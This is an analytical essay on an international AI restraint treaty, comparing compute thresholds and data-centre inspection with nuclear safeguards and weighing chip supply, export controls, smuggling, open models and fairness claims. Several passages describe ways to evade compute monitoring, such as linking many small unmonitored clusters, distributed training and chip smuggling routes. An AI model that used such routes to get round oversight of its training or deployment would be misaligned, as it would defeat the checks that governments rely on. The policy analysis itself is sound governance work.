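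The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. It also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, the approximate amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium. A thief would need nearly 1.9 tons of ordinary reactor fuel, at 4 percent enrichment, to get those 75 kilograms, and would then have to enrich it further. At 90 percent enrichment, the thief would need only 28 kilograms of uranium to get 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

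Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits, so these figures also affect the agency's budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, gives the example of plutonium, for which the IAEA uses 8 kilograms and the US Department of Energy uses 4. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The 20 percent line is also open to dispute. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, to whom Moore was responding, has raised concerns about fuel just below it.

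Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors at most reactors can count fuel items and check that they are intact. Enrichment plants are harder because the uranium is in bulk form. Their operators measure what enters and leaves, take stock periodically, and calculate how much is missing. Inspectors then test whether measurement error could explain the gap. This works because nobody can copy uranium, so taking a kilogram leaves the plant with a kilogram less.

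### What an AI inspector could measure

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that authorities can monitor a training run much as they monitor enrichment. The comparison works fairly well for the equipment, because inspectors can estimate how much computing a site's chips have done and compare it with what the operator declared.

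The nuclear analogy works much less well for AI models themselves. Testing a sample of uranium shows how enriched it is, which narrows down what anyone could do with it. A capable model has a far wider range of uses, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and no instrument measures how dangerous it is. Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so taking inventory won't reveal the theft.

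Scher and colleagues would prefer an agreement that limits what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and once it has been trained, a dangerous model may already exist. Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a threshold on training compute, with capability tests used only to adjust it. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, regulators would lower the threshold. They would need a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

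### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve them. Smaller runs need no permission. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹.

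The MIRI draft also requires any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. The H100 is a data-center chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do 989 trillion operations a second at the precision that the draft uses as its standard. If a training run achieves 40 percent of this, the largest cluster that can escape monitoring does

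16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that rate, training would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in five years. The chip limit therefore supports the ban, since few people would spend five years secretly training one model on aging chips. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 percent utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast. A patient government might be willing to wait two years.

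Someone might also link many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. The draft forbids this by counting linked chips as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover the link. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats such distributed training as one of the main ways someone could build a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or making them smaller.

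The middle-income state with 5,000 chips is far above the limit. If its chips were H100s, they could reach 10²² FLOP in 84 minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Almost all of the chips would have to be in monitored sites, although the draft lets private owners keep them.

The state's developers mostly adapt existing models, so a different limit would probably affect them first. The draft bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement. The 5,000 chips would reach that limit in 14 hours. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. The limit therefore allows typical fine-tuning of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, but could restrict fine-tuning of a much larger one.

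Nuclear specialists define breakout time as the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep it at about a year. Six days is much shorter, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't the equivalent of a bomb. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the level at which they expected danger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

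A company with 500,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in six days, while the state would need 19 months. Negotiators agreed on a breakout time for Iran, but they could not do the same for AI because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Even so, the companies with the most chips pose the most urgent breakout risk.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

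Scher and colleagues assume that AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, so the compute needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds. Engineers can also design a bomb that needs less uranium, but the amount doesn't fall that quickly. The table applies the assumed rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 chips | Time on 5,000 chips |
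| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 6 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 47 hours |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 203 days | 16 hours |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 68 days | 5 hours |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 23 days | 1.7 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 8 days | 35 minutes |

After a little over four years, developers could train this model with 10²² FLOP and would no longer need permission. By then, a run at the legal maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The treaty's unchanged limits would therefore allow much more capable models than they were meant to allow.

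Members could lower the thresholds, and both Miotti's draft and the MIRI draft provide for this. Lower thresholds would work for chips that inspectors already monitor. To keep up on unmonitored chips, members would also have to shrink the largest cluster that can escape monitoring. If they cut it by two-thirds a year from 16 H100s, it would fall to a single chip in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Inspectors would therefore have to search for smaller and smaller sites, which they are least likely to find.

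The MIRI draft's limits on research are meant to slow this erosion, but progress may be much faster than the draft assumes. Barnett cites estimates that training efficiency improves threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in less than 14 months. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

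Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it work longer on each problem. A limit on training compute would not cover this. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a limit on the compute used to run models would also become less effective, as more efficient methods did the same work with fewer operations. The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because running models at a dangerous scale might require large clusters, and Barnett points out that inspectors would already be monitoring those.

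A compute threshold could probably separate permitted from forbidden training for a few years, which would be valuable in an emergency. But it is a weak basis for a permanent promise of peaceful use unless members also control research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

### Whether general-purpose AI has a civilian version

Some writers think permitted AI cannot be separated from dangerous AI, even in principle. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that nuclear inspectors can monitor enrichment levels, whereas civilian and military AI are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, makes the argument more carefully. A general-purpose model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help army medics decide whom to treat first, and one that plans a retailer's deliveries could plan military supplies. Because such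 a model can do so many things, converting it to military use is easy. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, thinks narrower models are easier to tell apart and considers compute the most promising input to monitor.

The objection would defeat a treaty that banned military AI and allowed civilian AI, but the MIRI draft instead limits the size of training runs, regardless of who pays for them or what they are for. Inspectors would therefore not have to guess anyone's intentions. A hospital could not train a new frontier model, even though an army could go on using an existing one.

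An NPT member can build as many power reactors as it likes if it accepts inspections, because a reactor is useful without being a bomb. Under a compute cap, however, members would lose the most capable civilian models, because those would also be the most dangerous ones. They could still share narrow systems and older models under a peaceful-use promise.

Some AI systems are narrow, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company might describe a general-purpose model as a medical one to get an exception, but inspectors would see the code and training data first and could probably tell. A bigger problem is that narrow systems aren't always safe. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialized models could be dangerous despite using little compute. For example,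 a small model trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen, and a compute cap would not stop it. Governments would need other rules for such cases.

Older models have the advantage that people have already used them widely without a catastrophe. As of August 2026, Barnett still considered existing systems safe enough for a treaty to let people keep running them. But AI companies are racing to automate AI research. A model that could do this would be dangerous even without further training, because it could find the more efficient methods that gradually make the thresholds ineffective. So existing models can serve as the peaceful version of AI only if governments reach an agreement before companies build such a model.

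Inspectors would also have to check that chips supposedly running an old model weren't training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run models but not train large ones. Chips connected this way are probably the closest thing AI has to low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Unlike low-enriched uranium, they would become less of a safeguard if researchers found ways to train with slower connections.

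States also have to be willing to let inspectors in. Civilian and military nuclear work look alike until a late stage, but nuclear sites are mostly separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Even so, West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would use the NPT for industrial espionage. Unlike a nuclear site, a data center may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces at once. In the 1970s and 1980s the superpowers failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Telling a repair craft from a weapon would have required inspections that the United States considered too revealing. Under the MIRI draft, states would have to keep AI chips away from other computers where they can, and sensitive sites could receive less intrusive checks.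 These measures would help, but military data centers would still be hard to inspect.

### Which kinds of access are safest to share

A supplier would prefer to share things that it can later withdraw and that the recipient cannot quickly repurpose for forbidden training. The table lists forms of access, starting with the easiest to withdraw.

| Form of access | How the supplier can withdraw it | How much breakout it allows | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
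| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference access | Block the account, with immediate effect | Very little | Electricity from a reactor in another country |
| Hosted computing (renting chips in another country) | End the rental, with almost immediate effect | Some, but on the host's premises | A share in a foreign enrichment plant |
| Chips | Seize them, disable them remotely if they allow it, or refuse to replace them | A lot, if there are enough of them | Centrifuges |
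| Model weights | Not possible | Depends on the model | None |

If a supplier withholds reactor fuel, the reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel it has. A state that depends on inference access would have no such reserve, and its hospitals could lose a service overnight. Miotti's draft requires governments to be ready to withdraw access to a dangerous model in an emergency, so even a well-meaning supplier might have to cut off access. Inference access also carries some risk for the supplier, because developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. They would still need chips, and the training would count towards the cap.

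Hosted computing gives customers more freedom, since they can train their own models within the limits. The host can stop a forbidden run. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' purchases of AI chips and promote remote access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centers that are easy to track. Small buyers have good reason to be wary of relying on a host. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect share in an enrichment plant in France. The two governments fell out after Iran's 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. It later built its own centrifuges, and the NPT's members have argued ever since about whether Article IV entitles it to them.

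Chips resemble reactor fuel because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the owner has to go back to a supplier. But they are more like centrifuges in that the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. The MIRI draft includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. A state with its own chip factories could keep making chips for many years after withdrawing from the agreement.

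Weights are the hardest to control. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and would fit on a portable hard drive. Sixteen H100s have slightly more memory than that, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could run such a model. Nobody has found a way to prove that a government has deleted every copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that a bomb design is of limited use without uranium or plutonium, whereas someone with a model's weights can skip the enormous amount of computing needed to train it.

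But a supplier doesn't need to be able to take back a model that is safe in anyone's hands. Suppliers could therefore give away the weights of older models permanently and offer only inference access to the most capable permitted ones. The state with 5,000 chips could run the older models in its own monitored data centers, and if a quarrel cut off its access to the newer ones, its hospitals would still have tools, though worse ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are already free to download, so the state should not count the weights as much of a concession.

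## How concentrated chip production shifts bargaining power

Very few countries could be suppliers in such an exchange. Advanced AI chips come from a long chain of specialist companies, and at many steps only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government that can't buy a nuclear component from one manufacturer can at least try another, which isn't possible for some parts of the AI chip chain.

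The table shows the main steps. Its percentages come from *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) and are rough.

| Step | Main companies | Where they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (with Google) | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits (extreme ultraviolet, or EUV, lithography) | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Light-sensitive coatings for the silicon | Several, with over 90% of supply | Japan |
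| Manufacturing | TSMC, with about 92% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, with about 88% | South Korea |
| Joining chips and memory in one package | TSMC and ASE, with about 75% | Taiwan |

A more detailed map of the supply chain doesn't show much more bargaining power for poorer countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-center capacity, and records which of 47 countries and territories take part in each. American and Chinese companies appear at most or all levels of the chain. Many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have only a few elements, often at one or two levels, and some of these are foreign-owned. Vietnam's own companies supply one element, while four are produced on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Its government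 could close a foreign company's plant, but the company could build the next one elsewhere.

Most of the finished chips also go to a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, though some of their data centers are abroad. Africa has less than 1 percent, according to *LLM Harms* (2025).

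The middle-income state's 5,000 chips are a tiny amount by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the state's chips are H100s, then every five and a half hours Broadcom shipped as much computing power as the state owns.

### What other states could withhold

China produces nearly a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and India about 8 percent. A climate agreement can't achieve much without them, so they could hold out for lighter duties and money. A state with few chips and no way to make them has little such leverage, because its refusal would barely weaken a cap on AI training.

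Concentrated chip production undercuts the bargaining power that a weakest-link harm would otherwise give to poorer states. If suppliers can keep a state from getting enough chips to be dangerous, they don't need it to sign an agreement. They can offer it modest terms or no chips. The state's position would improve as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, because suppliers can't easily deny anyone a few dozen.

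Minerals are the obvious thing for a country to withhold, and China has shown that withholding them can work. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, then agreed to a pause in return for the United States suspending a new restriction on Chinese companies. Poorer countries have less leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and has limited exports, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and China refines most of it. According to *AI Chokepoints*, Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. The war in Iran interrupted those shipments in 2026, and memory makers in South Korea were badly exposed, but Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail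 the growth of AI computing.

The Netherlands has a far stronger position than any of these countries except China, yet it gained surprisingly little from that position. From 2022 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its second most advanced type of machine to China. The Dutch gave way in stages, and in October 2023 the United States extended its own law to some of the Dutch machines. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy official at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior American and Dutch officials about the talks. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for having held back earlier, and they mostly wanted to protect the alliance. ASML builds the light source for its best machines in San Diego and depends on other American technology, so a fight would have hurt the Netherlands more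 than the United States.

The Dutch never threatened to cut off the Americans, so we can't tell from this case what such a threat would have achieved. They did gain some time, and China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 percent in 2023. But a rich ally with a monopoly on the industry's most important machine gained only a delay, so a poor country with one mineral shouldn't expect much. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can gain influence by combining complementary strengths. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do a lot of damage together, but it is less clear why they would risk it for a country that makes no chips.

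Electricity and building sites have become more valuable in the past few years because AI companies are struggling to find enough power. The Gulf states have used their land, power and a great deal of money to attract data centers. In November 2025 the United States allowed two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. But many countries have land and power, so a developer can usually find another host. A host gains some leverage once the data center is built, but only until the chips need replacing.

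A large market also gives a state bargaining power. The European Union can make companies follow its rules as a condition of selling there, and India has enough customers that companies want access to its market. Most poorer states have too few customers for this, and their data is hard to use as leverage because developers have already copied most of what was public. Their votes would count if the leading states wanted a treaty that every country had endorsed, as they did when they extended the NPT in 1995, but suppliers can stop selling chips without a vote.

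Because poorer countries have so little to trade, they mostly receive AI as a gift. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes grants, technical help and credits for using Anthropic's models in low- and middle-income countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) welcomes the partnership's ambition but warns that a generation of health and education services could come to depend on one company's model, with no certainty about what happens when the subsidy ends.

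### American export policy since 2025

The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further and divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost without restriction, while about two dozen countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Each of the remaining 150 or so countries could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States.

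Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe this as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American sales and gaining leverage over undecided governments. The limit of 50,000 H100s would have been generous for most countries. It was ten times what the state with 5,000 chips owns, and that many H100s in one data center could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Governments were offended by their place in the ranking rather than the limit. India and Israel complained about being left out of the top group, and the rule mentioned no way to move up. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended a clearer path upwards, partly so that the policy would not seem designed to exclude the Global South permanently.

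The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. American chip companies and foreign governments had both objected to it, and the companies' objections probably counted for more. A supplier state's power is limited by its own exporters, who want customers. For the next year and a half, Washington mostly decided on exports case by case. It approved the Gulf sales, and in January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell the H200, a somewhat older Nvidia chip, to China.

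In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models, ordering Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Users abroad regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. DW reported that Washington lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made security commitments, but can reimpose them. Before the order, the risk of suddenly losing inference access had been hypothetical for a state that accepted such access as compensation.

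The policy at the end of 2026 is based on a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. It restores the earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the arms-embargoed ones, and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so a Brazilian company may need a license for chips that an American-owned competitor in Brazil can import without one.

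The rule also covers chips that are never shipped to China. A supplier anywhere needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If the state with 5,000 chips rented more than that to Chinese companies from one data center, or from several linked ones, it could have trouble buying replacements. Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

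Under these measures, the terms for a middle-income buyer dependent on the United States changed several times in under two years, usually for reasons that had to do with China. None of the measures was part of a bargain with the countries they affect, so they can't show how the United States would behave under a treaty. Still, a government that gave up advanced AI permanently in return for chips or access would have good reason to want the terms written into the treaty rather than left to the Commerce Department.

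### Chinese chips, smuggling and open models

Chatham House is more skeptical of American leverage. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the idea of American chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, partly because rising demand makes controls hard to enforce. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that the scarcity created by the same demand gives the United States more leverage. Both can be right, because a shortage makes an official sale more valuable and smuggling more profitable. A shortage also means that suppliers who promise chips to poor countries give up more to keep that promise, because American companies want the same chips.

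China is the only plausible rival supplier of chips, and for now it has few to spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Even where a substitute chip exists, a buyer may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers to switch suppliers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). China itself seems willing to accept that burden. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. An offer of chips gives the seller less leverage when the buyer would rather build its own industry than rely on the seller.

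Smuggling weakens the suppliers' position more directly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traces some of the routes through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Customs records are also consistent with smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

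Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* considers smuggling unlikely to close the gap between Chinese and American companies, because that would take millions of chips. This is much less reassuring for a government trying to enforce a cap than for one trying to stay ahead in a race, because a tenth of the median estimate of smuggled chips, gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks.

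Poorer states along the smuggling routes also have something useful to offer, which is help with enforcement. Malaysian customs officers are better placed than American ones to notice a container of servers leaving Malaysia. An AI agreement would need such help from dozens of governments, as well as access to their data centers for inspectors. Washington has so far responded to the smuggling by requiring licenses for Malaysia. Officials have little reason to inspect well if they gain nothing from it, so a better offer would be to pay for the customs work and give cooperative countries easier access to chips.

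Open-weight models give buyers a real choice that they don't have with chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using another index, finds an average lag of four months since January. Companies may have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true distance from the frontier is probably greater.

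The lag is longer in some areas that governments care about. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American test on 41 software flaws in which the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, and Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, achieved it on none. A cyber defense agency therefore still has reason to want closed models, although a hospital can do most of its ordinary work with a free one.

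Open models are most useful to countries that have the computers to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides countries into those with chips suited to training, those with chips suited only to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A country in the last group must still rent someone else's computers to run a free model, although it can choose among several providers.

A cap on training would probably reduce the value of the inference access that leading states offer as an inducement. Closed models are worth paying for now because they stay a few months ahead of open ones. If the cap held the frontier still, developers of open models would probably reach it within a year or so, and comparable access would be almost free. The leading states could prevent that by restricting open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a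 ban on open models this summer and decided against it. An agreement that included such a ban would take away poorer states' best alternative, so they should ask for compensation.

Other governments' ability to choose a supplier and bargain for better terms also depends on rivalry between the two main suppliers, the United States and China. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) observes that China has promoted open models while the United States has mostly sold closed ones, and that China's earlier infrastructure investments give it influence in much of Africa and Central Asia. An agreement to restrain AI would require the two countries to cooperate, and they could then set the terms of supply together. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future models even without an agreement.

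### What concentration can enforce

If a country breaks an agreement, suppliers can punish it by refusing to sell it chips. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold each year, so a country cut off from them would quickly fall behind. But the threat works best against the countries that were least likely to break the cap. No country is in a position to cut off the United States, where the companies that could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in days are based. The Dutch, Taiwanese and Koreans could try in theory, but the ASML case suggests that they wouldn't. China would suffer more from a cutoff, though it has some chip production of its own.

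Concentration could still help restrain the leaders by making them easier to monitor. Since a few companies own most of the chips, Belfield expects that regulators could focus on the largest 5 to 10. The American government could watch its five biggest owners of computing power far more easily than thousands of small ones. But it would decide for itself whether to do so, and China would want inspectors to confirm that it did. Export controls can't provide that confirmation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale but currently provide no way to find out.

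An agreement that suppliers can enforce may still be unfair. If the state with 5,000 chips signs because it would otherwise get no more, its signature shows only that it preferred the terms to the alternative its suppliers had chosen. The suppliers can reply that they owe nobody their best technology, and that everyone is safer if dangerous states can't buy it. This is a good reply when the condition is about safety, such as registering chips or admitting inspectors, but it doesn't justify using the same threat to get unrelated concessions. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy mention lower tariffs, higher military spending and looser regulation of American technology companies as concessions Washington might demand in exchange for chips.

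Harsh terms can also weaken enforcement over time by pushing customers to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS service to others in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Suppliers who fear a similar response have a reason to treat the European Union and other rich customers reasonably well. They know that the state with 5,000 chips couldn't afford to build an alternative.

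## Which claims of fairness each precedent supports

A state with little to bargain with can still argue that an agreement is unfair. Stronger states have some reason to listen, because a government that resents an agreement is less likely to help enforce it. Governments negotiating over AI would probably make seven claims of fairness, most of them familiar from nuclear or climate diplomacy.

| Claim | Nuclear precedent | Climate precedent | What it would require for AI |
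| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access as a right | Yes, under Article IV | Partly, through help with clean technology | A reliable supply of permitted AI, and people able to use it |
| Equal status | Promised in Article VI | No | The leaders stop too, and retire or share models that others may not build |
| Payment by those who caused the problem | No | In principle | Payments in proportion to past AI development |
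| Payment by those able to pay | Only in IAEA dues, which depend on national income | Yes | Payments in proportion to wealth |
| Compensation for forgone growth | No | Very little | Payments for what larger models would have earned |
| Compensation for harm | Only under separate treaties on reactor accidents | A voluntary fund that admits no liability | A fund or insurer that pays after an AI disaster |
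| A voice in decisions | Some | A strong one | Votes on the cap and on how to spend the money |

A treaty that copied only the NPT would offer states access to AI but no compensation for what they gave up. The climate regime offers money, but a treaty that copied only that regime would not promise states that they would end up equal to the states leading in AI.

### Access and equal status

The NPT's "inalienable right" is worth more to a state that already has nuclear technology than to one that hopes to receive it. A right to AI would have the same weakness. Few governments would object if the middle-income state with 5,000 chips used permitted models, but the right would mean little if nobody sold the state more chips or if it had no staff able to test the models. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) states that access without the capability to use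 AI "does not amount to inclusion".

The climate convention goes further on sharing technology. Under Article 4.5, developed countries must take "all practicable steps" to promote and finance transfers of clean technology, and a UN center helps developing countries choose and adopt it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests a similar hub for AI, but donors would have less reason of their own to fund it. A solar panel helps a country meet its climate pledge, whereas access to AI doesn't help a country stay under a cap on training, and extra chips make the cap easier to break.

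When states say that the leaders must stop too, they may want everyone to follow the same rule or to end up in the same position. A cap that binds every state from the same day provides the same rule, but it can leave states in unequal positions. American companies, for example, have already trained models with more than ten times the compute that a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow. Unless the agreement made them retire or share those models, they would keep systems that no other state could legally match. This would repeat the NPT's division between states that had tested a bomb by the cut-off date and states that hadn't. Hatz reports a similar criticism that plans relying on a club of advanced states could deepen global stratification, as critics say the nuclear regime has.

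A cap as high as the largest existing models would let other states catch up with the leaders if they could get the chips, which the NPT never allows a non-nuclear state to do. It would also permit more dangerous training than a lower cap would. A low cap would give states equal status only if the leaders gave up some of what they already have.

No climate treaty promises equality either. Some researchers proposed "contraction and convergence", under which every country's emissions per person would move towards the same level, but governments never adopted it. Even if every country cut its net emissions to zero, the rich ones would keep the factories, railways and savings that their past emissions helped produce.

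### Historical responsibility, premise by premise

The argument that industrialized countries should pay for climate change because they caused it rests on five premises:

1. Their emissions have harmed other people.
2. We can measure how much each country emitted.
3. They knew about the danger or should have known, or at least they benefited.
4. The country that would pay today is in some relevant sense the one that emitted in the past.
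5. They did not need to emit so much to escape poverty.

Simon Caney reviews the main objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice*. Several of them are weaker when applied to AI.

Ignorance is a serious excuse for early polluters, since a factory owner in 1850 had no idea that coal smoke would warm the planet. Caney reports two common replies: that nobody has been able to plead ignorance for several decades, and that it may be fair to charge people who acted innocently if they also gained from what they did. AI developers hardly have this excuse. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources. OpenAI called for further research on these risks and released the model anyway.

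Most of the people who burned coal in Victorian Britain are dead, so defenders of historical responsibility have to argue that the British state carries the debt, or that Britons alive today still benefit. Applying historical responsibility to AI largely avoids this problem, because most of the people who built and financed frontier models are alive and their companies still exist. Much past energy use also kept poor people warm and fed, and Caney notes that if poor countries may emit today in order to develop, rich countries can claim the same excuse for the years when they were poor. AI developers can't claim that excuse, because no one trained a frontier model to escape hunger.

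Measurement is harder for AI because several parties handle a system before it harms anyone. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized the system and the user who gave it a task. Each may be in a different country.

The argument fails because its premise about harm does not hold for AI. Past emissions have already warmed the planet and would continue to do damage even if everyone stopped emitting tomorrow. An AI restraint bargain is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened and never will if the bargain works.

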